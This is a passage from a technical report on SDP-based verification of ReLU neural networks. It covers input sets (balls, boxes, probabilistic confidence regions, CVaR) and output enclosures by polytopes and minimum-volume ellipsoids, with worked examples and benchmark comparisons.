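Fast verifiers often make the opposite replacement, putting a box around a ball. Bound propagation methods carry linear bounds on the neurons from layer to layer, and most of them construct these bounds over boxes. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SDP-CROWN* that the smallest box around a ball of radius ρ has corners at distance √n·ρ from the center. Replacing the ball with this box leaves the bound on cᵀx unchanged when c points along an axis, but increases it by a factor of √n when c points along a diagonal. For a random direction the factor is about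 √(2n/π), which is 22 for 784 pixels. For typical dense weights, then, putting a box around a ball loosens the bound far more than putting a ball around a box.

SDP-CROWN derives its linear bounds from an SDP over the ball and adds one parameter per layer. On an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons, it certified 63.5% of the test images against changes of limited Euclidean length, while α-CROWN, the box-based method it extends, certified 2.5%. A crude baseline that multiplies together limits on how much each layer can stretch its input certified 47.5%. Both SDP-CROWN and α-CROWN also enclose hidden layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the input set.

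A weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid. This does not loosen the SDP of this report, because P can describe an ellipsoid in any orientation. SDP-CROWN encloses the tilted ellipsoid in an axis-aligned one to stay fast. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the exact image of the input ellipsoid at the first layer and replaces the computationally demanding semidefinite condition with a simpler sufficient one. On one handwritten-digit network, the method raised the share of certified images from 33% to 90.5%, and attacks showed that at most 98.5% could be certified. The method also has more freedom in choosing the slopes of its linear bounds, and separate tests of the two changes showed that both helped.

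### Confidence regions for random inputs

If sensor noise has no hard limit, no bounded set contains every possible input. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, instead use a p-level confidence region, which is a set that contains the random input X with probability at least p.

Let X have mean x̄ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ. Both of their regions have the form

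(x − x̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄) ≤ k,

which is an ellipsoid with shape matrix V = kΣ. The variable u = Σ^(−1/2)(X − x̄) has mean zero and covariance I, and the inequality becomes ‖u‖² ≤ k.

If X is Gaussian, ‖u‖² is the sum of the squares of n independent standard normal variables, so it follows the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. The right k is therefore the p-quantile of that distribution, χ²ₙ(p).

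If we know only the mean and the covariance, Chebyshev's inequality gives k = n/(1 − p). *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality* (2013) derives it from Markov's inequality: the average of ‖u‖² is n, so the probability that ‖u‖² exceeds k is at most n/k. No smaller k works for every distribution, because some distributions put all their probability on the center and on a sphere just outside the smaller ellipsoid. The formula assumes the exact mean and covariance are known, and *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (2015) treats the case where they are estimated from samples.

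For n = 2 and p = 0.95, the Gaussian region has k = 5.99 and the Chebyshev region has k = 40. The Chebyshev region is larger because it doesn't assume the distribution is known. Its ellipse is 2.6 times as wide in every direction and has 6.7 times the area. For n = 10, the values of k are 18.3 and 200, so the Chebyshev ellipsoid is 3.3 times as wide.

Verification now proceeds as before. Let E be a p-level confidence region, and suppose the SDP proves that f maps E into the safe set. Whenever X lies in E, the output f(X) is safe, so

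Pr(f(X) is safe) ≥ Pr(X lies in E) ≥ p.

To find the best guarantee, a user can search over k by bisection for the largest ellipsoid that the SDP still certifies.

Fazlyab and colleagues tested the method on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. The input was Gaussian with mean (1, 1) and covariance [1 0; 0 2]. At the 95% level, the input ellipse extends 2.45 from the center along the first axis and 3.46 along the second. They computed the smallest output ellipse that the SDP could certify, then plotted it with 10,000 sampled outputs and the image of the input ellipse. They report only the plots, not the areas or the share of samples inside, so the test does not measure how conservative the ellipses are.

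The guarantee can be very conservative. Let ten inputs be independent standard normal variables, and let the network output y = ReLU(x₁). The Gaussian ellipsoid gives the bound y ≤ 4.28 with probability at least 95%, but y exceeds 4.28 only about once in 100,000 draws. The bound is loose because the ellipsoid allows for large deviations in all ten inputs, nine of which do not affect y.

### Choosing the shape of the region

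The same waste occurs with Chebyshev's inequality, and there it is easy to reduce. Markov's inequality applies to any weighted sum of squares. For every positive semidefinite matrix M, the region

(x − x̄)ᵀM(x − x̄) ≤ tr(MΣ)/(1 − p)

contains X with probability at least p. The choice M = Σ⁻¹ gives the ellipsoid above, and M = I gives an older spherical version. *A New Generalization of Chebyshev Inequality for Random Vectors* (2007) shows that the first never has more volume than the second. If two sensors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.99, the disc has about seven times the area of the ellipse.

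But the region of least volume does not always give the best bound, as we saw with the ball around a box. For ten independent inputs with variance 1, choosing M = Σ⁻¹ gives the bound x₁ ≤ √200, about 14.1, at the 95% level. If the only nonzero entry of M is the weight on x₁, the region is a strip and the bound is √20, about 4.5.

The matrix P for this region is linear in M, so the solver can choose M together with the other unknowns, as long as M ⪰ 0. A full M adds n(n + 1)/2 unknowns instead of one, while a diagonal M adds n. When M is diagonal, P is the matrix of a box whose half-width in each coordinate is the standard deviation divided by √(1 − p).

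In ten dimensions, that box may contain X with a probability well below 95%. The certificate is still valid, because it uses one M at a time and the region for each M contains X with high enough probability. For the same reason, local bounds have to hold on the region that the solver finally chooses, so the user must not compute them from the box.

### Limiting the severity of rare failures

A 95% guarantee does not cover the other 5% of cases. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) limits how bad those cases can be on average. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. Worst-case CVaR is the largest such average over all distributions with a given mean and covariance.

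For the input, Kishida takes −[x;1]ᵀP[x;1] as the loss and requires its worst-case CVaR to be at most zero. Individual inputs may violate [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0, but the expression must be nonnegative on average over the worst fraction ε of cases. The inequality therefore holds with probability at least 1 − ε.

The main LMI does not change. For every x, it gives

[x;f(x);1]ᵀS[x;f(x);1] ≤ −[x;1]ᵀP[x;1],

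because the neuron term is nonnegative. The safety loss on the left is never larger than the input loss on the right, so its worst-case CVaR is at most zero too.

This argument works only if the inequality holds for every x, including inputs far from the mean, so the neuron constraints must also hold everywhere. Kishida mentions local bounds as a way to tighten the method, but bounds computed from a bounded set are valid here only if the random input can never leave that set. The older method uses a confidence region, so we can compute local bounds over that region, which may make the method tighter in practice.

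To test whether a matrix P satisfies the input condition, let Ω be the average of [x;1][x;1]ᵀ, which depends only on the mean and covariance. P passes if there are a matrix N ⪰ 0 and a number β such that

N + P + β[0 0; 0 1] ⪰ 0 and εβ + tr(ΩN) ≤ 0.

In this test, P can also describe sets other than ellipsoids. It can be a polytope matrix (Hx − h)ᵀΓ(Hx − h) or a matrix that satisfies the auxiliary LMI for a zonotope. The set must still be large enough to pass. For example, a half-space in any number of dimensions passes at ε = 0.05 if its boundary lies at least √19, or about 4.4, standard deviations beyond the mean. P also enters both conditions linearly, so the solver could choose it together with N, β and the neuron multipliers, although Kishida usually fixes P in advance.

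For ellipsoids with the shape of Σ⁻¹, Kishida proves that the method gives the Chebyshev ellipsoid with ε = 1 − p. The average of ‖u‖² over all cases is n, so its average over the worst fraction ε of cases is at most n/ε. In a test on a two-dimensional control system whose neural controller had three hidden neurons, the method and Chebyshev's inequality produced identical ellipsoids for the next state at all three levels. However, if the LMI uses no local bounds, the certificate for a Chebyshev ellipsoid also limits the average loss in the worst cases.

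Kishida's second test used 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits and a network with 32 hidden neurons. The random inputs came from six distributions, all with the mean and covariance of the images of the digit 6. The margin is the score for 6 minus the highest other score.

| Input distribution | Share classified as 6 | Average margin in the worst 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 6.45 |
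| Normal | 100% | 4.28 |
| Power law | 97.3% | 3.94 |
| Lognormal | 98.6% | 3.87 |
| Weibull | 98.5% | 3.83 |
| Student's t | 94.3% | −0.09 |

The t-distribution, which produces the most extreme inputs, is the only distribution with a negative average in the last column. A reader could not have inferred this from its 94.3% of correct answers.

These figures describe simulated inputs and provide little information about the certificate. As printed, the safety condition requires a sum of products (f₆ − fᵢ)(f₆ − fⱼ), with nonnegative weights, to be at most zero. If 6 has the highest score, all these products are positive, so the condition does not express correct classification. A linear condition fᵢ − f₆ ≤ 0 for each wrong digit i would express it. Neither test compares a polytope or zonotope with an ellipsoid, so the tests do not measure the benefit of the wider choice of input sets.

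### What covariance leaves out

Methods that use only the mean and covariance cannot distinguish a symmetric distribution from a skewed one with the same mean and covariance. Karam, Fiacchini and Tacchi-Bénard (2026), in *Beyond Ellipsoids*, examined this limitation in a two-dimensional control system with random disturbances and a limited actuator. They looked for a region that contains the long-run error with probability at least 80%, and measured its size by the scale of the smallest copy of the permitted box that contains it. The ellipsoid from the quadratic method had a scale of about 0.75 for both Gaussian and skewed disturbances. Regions described by polynomials of degree eight had scales of 0.46 for Gaussian disturbances and 0.59 for skewed ones.

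The polynomials require moments of the disturbance up to degree eight, which are harder to estimate than a covariance. They also take longer to compute. With three state variables and two actuators, the solver needed 130 seconds for degree two and 931 seconds for degree eight. Even the degree-eight regions are conservative because they rely on Markov's inequality.

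## Enclosing the outputs in a polytope

If the user already has a safe set, the matrix S is known. Often there isn't one, for example when an engineer wants to know everything a controller can do or needs the possible outputs as the starting point for another calculation. The verifier must then find a set that encloses the reachable set. A polytope is convenient because the solver can work on one flat side at a time.

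### One SDP for each side

The half-space cᵀy ≤ d contains every output if cᵀf(x) ≤ d for all x in X. Its matrix is

S = [0 0 0; 0 0 c; 0 cᵀ −2d],

because [x;f(x);1]ᵀS[x;f(x);1] = 2cᵀf(x) − 2d. The vector c is the facet direction, and d is the offset. For a controlled system with next state Ax + Bf(x), the matrix becomes

S = [0 0 Aᵀc; 0 0 Bᵀc; cᵀA cᵀB −2d].

For a fixed c, minimizing d as in the first section gives the smallest offset the SDP can prove. Fazlyab and colleagues repeat this for a list of directions c₁, …, cₘ and intersect the resulting half-spaces. The SDPs are independent, so they can run in parallel, and a user can add a direction later without recomputing the old offsets. The intersection is bounded only if the directions point all around the output space, which takes at least n + 1 directions in n dimensions.

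If the safe set is a polytope, its facet directions are the right ones to use. The network is safe if the offset proved for each direction is no larger than the permitted one, and no other directions are needed for the test.

### Two neurons on a disc

Let y₁ = max(0, x₁) and y₂ = max(0, x₂), with x in the unit disc. If both inputs are positive, the output equals the input. Otherwise at least one output is zero. The reachable set is therefore the quarter disc y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0, y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1, whose area is π/4, about 0.785.

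The SDP can prove the curved part of this description from the disc constraint and the two neuron equations:

1 − y₁² − y₂² = (1 − x₁² − x₂²) + Σ [2yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) + (xᵢ − yᵢ)²].

For any direction c of length 1, adding two more squares gives an offset of 1:

2(1 − cᵀy) = (1 − y₁² − y₂²) + (y₁ − c₁)² + (y₂ − c₂)².

With c = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), this proves y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ 1. The neuron constraints directly give −y₁ ≤ 0 and −y₂ ≤ 0. The four coordinate directions ±e₁ and ±e₂ therefore give the unit square, which has area 1. The direction (1, 1) has length √2, so its offset is √2. The line y₁ + y₂ = √2 cuts a triangle off the square's corner at (1, 1), leaving an area of 2√2 − 2, about 0.828.

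All five offsets are exact, since the quarter disc touches each line. The same is true in every other direction. If c₁ > 0 and c₂ < 0, for example, the true maximum of cᵀy is c₁, and the proof is c₁ − cᵀy = c₁(1 − y₁) + |c₂|y₂. Extra directions between the two positive axes, evenly spaced by angle, bring the polytope close to the quarter disc:

| Directions | Area | Excess over the quarter disc |
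|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.215 |
| 5 | 0.828 | 0.043 |
| 7 | 0.796 | 0.010 |
| 11 | 0.788 | 0.003 |

Halving the angle between neighboring directions reduces the excess to about a quarter of its previous size. An ellipse has no corners, so it fits the same set differently, as the next section shows.

### Shape error and SDP error

Entesari and Fazlyab distinguish two sources of error in an enclosure. Shape mismatch error arises because the chosen directions do not fit the reachable set, and it remains even if every offset is exact. Propagation error arises because the bounding method returns offsets that are too large. When the method is an SDP, the propagation error on each side of the polytope is the relaxation gap for that side.

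On the disc, all the error was shape error. Moving the disc produces both kinds. Let x range over the disc with center (−3/2, −3/2) and radius 5/2, so that each pre-activation ranges over [−4, 1]. The reachable set now consists of a small region near the origin and two thin spikes, which run along the axes to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 1, but without local bounds the SDP proves only 25/24:

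2(25/24 − y₁ − y₂) = ⅓(25/4 − (x₁ + 3/2)² − (x₂ + 3/2)²) + (4/3) Σ [yᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) + (yᵢ − xᵢ/2 − ¾)²].

The bounds on y₁ and y₂ are also 25/24, as they were for the interval [−4, 1].

| Set | Area with exact offsets | Area with SDP offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Polytope with directions ±e₁, ±e₂ | 1.000 | 1.085 |
| The same, with (1, 1) added | 0.500 | 0.543 |
| Reachable set | 0.137 | |

Adding one direction halves the area, whereas making the offsets exact would reduce it by only 8%. With exact offsets, the five directions give the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is the smallest convex set containing all the outputs, so no polytope containing them can be smaller. To get an area closer to 0.137, a user would have to split the input set and enclose the outputs of each part separately.

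Adding directions does not reduce the SDP error. Each offset is the largest value of cᵀ⟨f(x)⟩ over the relaxation's moment matrices, provided the SDP and its dual have the same optimal value. As the user adds directions, the polytope shrinks toward the set of average outputs ⟨f(x)⟩ that the relaxation allows, but always contains that set.

Networks with a single output have no shape error in this sense, because an interval has only two directions. They therefore show the SDP error by itself. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the output of random networks with ten inputs, 100 networks for each depth, and compared the SDP with an exact mixed-integer solver:

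| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | SDP bound | Linear programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 |
| 5 | not available | 218.8 | 3,004.9 |

The average SDP bound was 5% too high with one hidden layer and 24% too high with two. With three or more layers there is no exact value for comparison, but the widening gap between the two relaxations suggests that depth makes offsets much harder to bound.

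Khalife and colleagues tested larger networks from ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and bounded each of the five outputs from above and below. For the first output, the average interval had a width of 373 with α-CROWN, 182 with an SDP that treats neurons one at a time, and 128 with an SDP that also links neurons in groups of up to ten. All three methods use the same fixed axis directions, so these differences are entirely propagation error. The SDPs were much slower, needing about 8 and 239 seconds of solver time per bound, while α-CROWN took about 3 seconds per network.

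### Why the directions come first

The ideal enclosure would be the polytope of least volume with a given number of sides. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) state this goal in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Hu and colleagues say such a polytope is difficult to find directly, so in their method the user must supply the directions and the solver chooses only the offsets.

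Optimizing over c and d together is not a convex problem, even though S is linear in both and the LMI therefore remains a convex constraint. Multiplying c and d by the same positive number leaves the half-space unchanged, so minimizing d makes sense only if c has a fixed length, and the vectors of a fixed length do not form a convex set.

Volume is also not a convex function of the polytope's directions and offsets, so a solver that searches for better directions can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Suppose the reachable set is the square [−1, 1]², which has area 4. Its sides can be listed by the directions e₁, e₂, −e₁, −e₂, each with offset 1, or in the order e₂, −e₁, −e₂, e₁ with the same offsets. If volume were convex, the average of the two lists would describe a polytope with an area of at most 4. But the average describes the diamond |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2, whose area is 8.

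When the polytope also serves as an input set, the constraints become nonconvex too, because the input matrix contains HᵀΓH, a product of unknown directions H and unknown multipliers Γ. Gronski, Ben Sassi and colleagues study program analysis problems of this type in *Template Polyhedra and Bilinear Optimization*. Their constraints are bilinear, meaning linear in each of two groups of unknowns but not in both together. Specialized algorithms exist for the special case where a template, a list of directions, is fixed in advance.

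A solver can still choose a single direction if it is given a point p to exclude from the enclosure. It maximizes cᵀp − d subject to the LMI and ‖c‖ ≤ 1. This problem is convex, and if the optimal value is positive, it equals the distance from p to the new half-space. In the disc example, the unit square has one corner outside the reachable set, at (1, 1). Using that corner as p gives the direction (1, 1)/√2. Using the two corners created by this cut gives the directions at 22.5° and 67.5°, which completes the seven-direction polytope in the first table. The method requires solving a sequence of SDPs and does not guarantee the least volume, but it avoids adding directions where the fit is already good.

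Khalife and colleagues use the same freedom for a safe set that is not convex. Two of the ACAS Xu properties require that the first output is never the smallest, so at least one of y₂, …, y₅ must be no larger than y₁. They look for nonnegative weights λᵢ, not all zero, such that

λ₁(y₂ − y₁) + λ₂(y₃ − y₁) + λ₃(y₄ − y₁) + λ₄(y₅ − y₁) ≤ 0

for every input. If the sum is at most zero, at least one of the differences must be too, though it may be a different one for different inputs. The weights determine c, so the solver chooses the direction. When no weights work, the verifier splits the input set and tries again on each part. In this way they verified both properties on all the networks to which the properties apply.

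### Axes and octagonal pairs

The simplest template uses only the axis directions. For n outputs, it gives a box with 2n sides, which bounds each output separately without limiting how the outputs relate to each other. The octagonal template adds the directions ±eᵢ ± eⱼ for every pair of outputs, which bounds their sums and differences. It has 2n² directions in total, which is eight for two outputs, 32 for four and 200 for ten. Hu and colleagues used the eight-direction version for a system with two state variables, and their plots show a close fit.

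The octagonal template fits less well in higher dimensions. Suppose the reachable set is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The corners of the smallest box around it are at distance √n from the center. For n ≥ 3, the octagonal template only reduces the distance to the farthest point to √(n/2). With ten outputs, the template uses 200 directions to reduce this distance from 3.16 to 2.24. Hu and colleagues warn that finding good facets in high dimensions can be prohibitively hard, and recommend ellipsoids in that case.

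Sometimes the system can be divided instead. Gates and colleagues analyze groups of agents, such as a platoon of vehicles, and compute a separate enclosure for each agent from its own state and its neighbors' states. For ten agents with two state variables each, an octagonal template would have 800 directions for the whole group but a total of 80 if each agent had its own template. The separate enclosures cannot represent relations between the agents' next states, such as a guaranteed distance between two vehicles.

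### Directions from samples

A user can also run the network on sample inputs and apply principal component analysis to the outputs. This finds the perpendicular directions along which the sampled outputs vary most and least, and these directions set the orientation of a box. The enclosure is valid even if the samples are unrepresentative, because they influence only the directions, and solving the SDP gives a valid offset for any direction.

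A rotated box can be worse than an axis-aligned one. If the inputs are uniform on the unit disc, the principal components of the two-neuron outputs are the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). The box with these directions has an area of √2, about 1.41, while the axis-aligned box has an area of 1. Combining the two templates reduces the area to 0.828, and all of the improvement over the axis-aligned box comes from the direction (1, 1).

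Kim, Bak and Duggirala (2021), in *Automatic Dynamic Parallelotope Bundles for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, found similarly mixed results on systems without neural networks. They compared fixed diagonal directions with two adaptive rules. One uses principal components, and the other fits a linear map to the samples and transforms the old directions by the map's inverse. For each system, every method used the axes plus the same number of other directions. The table gives the total volume of the enclosures over 70 to 200 time steps.

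| System | Fixed diagonals | Principal components | Fitted linear map | Best mixture of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2.86 | 1.51 | 0.228 | 0.189 |
| Jet engine | 66,182 | 84,191 | 58,200 | 5,204 |
| Neuron model | 202 | 83.9 | 154 | 73.1 |
| SIR epidemic model | 0.0209 | 0.117 | 0.0014 | 0.107 |

Principal components did worse than the fixed diagonals on two of the four systems. A mixture was best on every system except the epidemic model, but Kim and colleagues found no ratio that worked well on all four. The differences are large partly because each enclosure is the input set for the next, so errors build up with the number of steps.

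### Carrying directions through the layers

The rule of Entesari and Fazlyab needs no samples, because it reads the directions from the network's weights. Suppose the inputs to a layer satisfy Cx ≤ d, where the rows of C are the template, and the layer computes y = Wx + b. If W is invertible, then x = W⁻¹(y − b), and the outputs satisfy

CW⁻¹y ≤ d + CW⁻¹b.

The rows of CW⁻¹ are therefore exactly the right directions. When W has no inverse, the rule uses CW⁺, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.

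For example, take W = [1 1; 0 1] and the box [−1, 1]². Applying W twice gives y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and y₂ = x₂, so the image is a parallelogram with area 4. The smallest axis-aligned box around it has area 12, and the octagonal template gives an area of 8. The adaptive rule finds the directions ±(1, −2) and ±(0, 1), which give the parallelogram exactly.

The full procedure has a few more steps:

- If a layer has more outputs than inputs, its outputs lie in a flat subspace. The rule adds a pair of opposite directions for each dimension in which the outputs cannot vary.
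- After a ReLU, the rule adds −eᵢ for every neuron, because the outputs cannot be negative.
- At the end, it compares the directions in pairs and drops one of any two whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab set the threshold at 0.98, which corresponds to an angle of about 11°.

If every weight matrix has full rank, the resulting polytope is bounded. For a controlled system, the method computes one set of directions for Ax and another for Bf(x), and uses both.

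When a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, CW⁺ is only a heuristic. For example, W = [1 0 1; 0 1 1] maps the cube [−1, 1]³ to a hexagon with area 12. The rule gives the directions ±(2, −1), ±(−1, 2) and ±(1, 1), which enclose an area of 16 even with exact offsets. The four axis directions also give 16, while the octagonal template gives exactly 12. Some fixed directions are therefore worth including alongside the adaptive ones.

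Entesari and Fazlyab compute the offsets by branch and bound, not with an SDP. DeepPoly, a fast method based on linear bounds, bounds the network on each piece of the initial box. The offsets are accurate to a chosen tolerance, so shape error dominates. They compared their method with two others, ReachLP and ReachLipBnB, each with its own template:

| System | Method | Optimization problems | Total time |
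|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, 2 state variables | Adaptive directions | 74 | 9.96 s |
| | ReachLipBnB | 4 per time step | 2.45 s |
| | ReachLP, guided splitting | 4 per time step | 1.08 s |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables, 12 time steps | Adaptive directions | 426 | 214 s |
| | ReachLipBnB | 16 per time step | 2,170 s |
| | ReachLP, guided splitting | 12 per time step | 18.8 s |

On the quadrotor, adaptive directions were ten times as fast as ReachLipBnB despite solving more problems, since each problem took about 0.5 seconds instead of 11. ReachLP with uniform splitting did not finish within 27 hours. The adaptive method's sets are tighter in the plots, especially at later time steps. But the methods also compute offsets differently, so the plots do not show how much of the improvement comes from the rule for choosing directions. The rule would also work with SDP offsets, but the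 comparison did not include that combination.

### A controller with 180 directions per plane

A user who considers only two outputs at a time can use many directions instead of carefully choosing a few. Khalife and colleagues did this for the 27-input aircraft controller from the first section, which has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They enclosed its four outputs in two planes, (y₁, y₂) and (y₃, y₄), using 180 directions in each. This required solving 360 SDPs, which took about 0.08 seconds each.

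| Method | Total time | Comparison with the SDP offsets |
|---|---|---|
| SDP | 28.5 s | |
| NNV | 18.6 s | SDP about 6.4% tighter on average |
| α-CROWN | 3.6 s | SDP about 1.2% tighter on average |
| CORA | 0.19 s | no average given |

NNV and α-CROWN used the same directions as the SDP, so the percentages measure only propagation error. CORA encloses the outputs in a zonotope instead of working from a list of directions. The 1.2% improvement over α-CROWN is modest for eight times the computing time, and much smaller than the difference on ACAS Xu.

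The time per direction may not be typical. In the same paper's tests on random networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the four bounds for two outputs took 11 seconds with ten inputs and 18 seconds with 40, or roughly 3 to 4 seconds per bound.

For a roughly round set, 180 directions are more than enough. A polygon with 180 evenly spaced sides around a disc exceeds the disc's area by only 0.01%, compared with 1.3% for 16 sides and 5.5% for eight. But the two polygons contain no information about how coordinates in different planes are related, such as y₁ and y₃. Covering all four dimensions with directions 2° apart would take several hundred thousand SDPs, or about ten hours even at 0.08 seconds each.

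## Enclosing the outputs in a minimum-volume ellipsoid

A single SDP determines the center, orientation and axis lengths of the enclosing ellipsoid, whereas a polytope enclosure needs a list of directions in advance and an SDP for each one. With ten outputs, the ellipsoid has 65 unknowns, while the octagonal template has 200 directions and therefore needs 200 SDPs.

### Volume and its logarithm

Like an input ellipsoid, the output ellipsoid is the set of all outputs y with ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1, where A is now a symmetric positive definite matrix. The map y ↦ Ay + b turns the ellipsoid into the unit ball and multiplies every volume by det A, so the ellipsoid's volume is the unit ball's volume divided by det A. In two dimensions, its area is π/det A.

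The smallest ellipsoid therefore has the largest det A. The solver minimizes −log det A, which is a convex function. To see this, move from A in the direction of any symmetric matrix D:

log det(A + tD) = log det A + Σ log(1 + tλᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A^(−1/2)DA^(−1/2). Every term of the sum is concave in t, so −log det A is convex along every line. The choice of unknown matters here. In terms of the shape matrix V = A⁻², the volume is proportional to √det V, and log det V is concave, so minimizing it is not a convex problem.

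Strictly speaking, an SDP has a linear objective. Mittal and Hanasusanto (2018) note in *Finding Minimum Volume Circumscribing Ellipsoids Using Generalized Copositive Programming* that minimizing −log det A is equivalent to minimizing −(det A)^(1/n) in n dimensions. The second problem can be rewritten with a linear objective and a few more LMIs, and some modeling software does this automatically.

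### Making the condition linear

The matrix that describes the ellipsoid to the verifier is

S = [0 0 0; 0 A² Ab; 0 bᵀA bᵀb−1].

For a half-space, S was linear in the unknown offset, but for an ellipsoid it contains the quadratic terms A², Ab and bᵀb, so the verifier's matrix inequality is no longer an LMI. Fazlyab and colleagues fix this with a Schur complement, a standard way to replace a quadratic matrix inequality with a larger linear one.

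Take one hidden layer, with f(x) = W₁z₁ + b₁ and ξ = [x; z₁; 1]. Define F by

Fᵀ = [0  AW₁  Ab₁+b],

so that Fᵀξ = Af(x) + b. If e is the vector with a 1 in its last entry and zeros elsewhere, then M_out(S) = FFᵀ − eeᵀ. Let G = M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) − eeᵀ. The verifier needs G + FFᵀ ⪯ 0, and this is equivalent to

[G F; Fᵀ −I] ⪯ 0.

The proof multiplies the larger matrix by [ξ; w]ᵀ on the left and [ξ; w] on the right, which gives ξᵀGξ + 2wᵀFᵀξ − ‖w‖². For a fixed ξ, this is largest at w = Fᵀξ, where it equals ξᵀ(G + FFᵀ)ξ. So the first expression is never positive for any ξ and w exactly when the second is never positive for any ξ.

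Since F is linear in A and b, the larger inequality is an LMI. The complete problem is

minimize −log det A subject to [G F; Fᵀ −I] ⪯ 0,

and the unknowns are A, b and the multipliers in P and Q. For n outputs, A and b contribute n(n + 3)/2 unknowns, and the LMI gains n rows. In a deeper network, F uses the weights and biases of the last layer. For a controlled system, y is the next state, which is also a linear function of ξ, so the same step works.

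*Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (2021) extends the method to networks with several inputs, each in its own ellipsoid, and applies it to fault detection. Each input ellipsoid adds one quadratic constraint, and the Schur complement is unchanged.

### Two ways to avoid the extra rows

If the user fixes the center in advance, the Schur complement is unnecessary. Kishida places the center at the origin and describes the ellipsoid by yᵀMy ≤ 1. The unknown M enters S linearly, and the objective becomes −log det M. This works well if the outputs are spread around the origin. ReLU outputs often aren't, and the example below shows how much larger this can make the ellipsoid.

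The center can also stay free. For a finite set of points, *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) describes a reduction to ellipsoids centered at the origin in one more dimension. Each point gets an extra coordinate equal to 1, and the slice of the larger ellipsoid at height 1 is the answer. The same reduction works in the verifier, which then has to prove

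[y;1]ᵀN[y;1] ≤ 1

with the largest possible det N. Completing the square turns the left side into (y − c)ᵀM(y − c) + δ, and det N = δ det M. The slice is an ellipsoid with matrix M₀ = M/(1 − δ), so

det N = δ(1 − δ)ⁿ det M₀.

The best δ is 1/(n + 1) for every slice, so maximizing det N also maximizes det M₀, and the SDP returns the same ellipsoid as before. This SDP has one more unknown than the version with A and b, but its LMI is the same size.

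### The Löwner–John theorem

Every bounded convex set with an interior has exactly one enclosing ellipsoid of least volume. This is the Löwner–John ellipsoid, whose history Mittal and Hanasusanto trace to the late 1930s. It is affine-invariant, meaning that if we stretch, rotate or shift the set, the ellipsoid changes in the same way. The result does not depend on whether the user measures a distance in meters or feet.

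The theorem also limits how badly the ellipsoid can fit. If we shrink it toward its center by a factor of n, it lies entirely inside the convex set. In two dimensions, for example, the ellipse at half its size always fits inside. For sets that are symmetric about a center, a factor of √n is enough. The guarantee is useful for lengths but weak for volume when n is large, since shrinking the ellipsoid by a factor of n divides its volume by nⁿ.

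A reachable set is usually not convex. When it is not, the guarantee applies to its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For the moved disc in the previous section, the hull is a triangle of area 0.5. The smallest ellipse around this triangle has area 2π/(3√3), about 1.209, which is almost nine times the area of the reachable set.

### The least ellipsoid the SDP can certify

By the theorem, a smallest ellipsoid exists, but finding it can be very hard even without a neural network. Mittal and Hanasusanto review which cases are tractable. If the set is the convex hull of a list of points, or a union of ellipsoids, an algorithm can find the ellipsoid in polynomial time. If the set is a polytope given by linear inequalities, or an intersection of ellipsoids, the problem is NP-hard.

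They also give an exact reformulation, which uses a matrix inequality much like the one above and requires a certain matrix to be valid on the whole set. In the second section's terms, the solver would have to search the full cone C(X). Replacing the cone with a tractable part of it gives an SDP whose ellipsoid contains the set but may be larger than necessary.

For polytopes, they prove that their SDP never does worse than enlarging the largest ellipsoid inside the polytope by a factor of n. The older approximation based on the S-procedure never does better than this enlarged ellipsoid, whose volume can exceed that of the SDP's ellipsoid by an arbitrarily large factor. The choice of valid inequalities can therefore greatly affect the volume of the computed ellipsoid, even when the set is known exactly.

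The same difficulty arises with the neurons. The "minimum-volume" ellipsoid is the smallest one that the verifier's multipliers can certify, but an even smaller ellipsoid may well contain all the outputs.

### The smallest ellipse around the quarter disc

The two neurons of the previous section, y₁ = max(0, x₁) and y₂ = max(0, x₂) with x in the unit disc, show how large the difference can be. Their reachable set is a quarter disc of area 0.785, which is convex, so the Löwner–John theorem applies directly.

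Rotate the coordinates by 45°, so that u = (y₁ + y₂)/√2 runs along the diagonal and v = (y₁ − y₂)/√2 runs across it. The smallest ellipse is

4(u − ½)² + 4(√2 − 1)v² ≤ 1.

The ellipse touches the quarter disc at its three corners and at the middle of the arc. On the arc, v² = 1 − u², so the left side becomes a convex quadratic function of u. This function equals 1 at both ends, u = 1/√2 and u = 1, so it is at most 1 in between, and the ellipse contains the whole arc. The ellipse has semi-axes of 0.5 and about 0.777, and its area is (π/4)√(1 + √2), or about 1.220.

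John's conditions prove that no smaller ellipse exists. Rescale the plane so that this ellipse becomes the unit disc, and call the contact points pᵢ. The conditions require positive weights wᵢ for which

Σ wᵢpᵢ = 0 and Σ wᵢpᵢpᵢᵀ = I.

| Contact point in the original plane | Rescaled point | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.646 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | (1, 0) | 0.146 |
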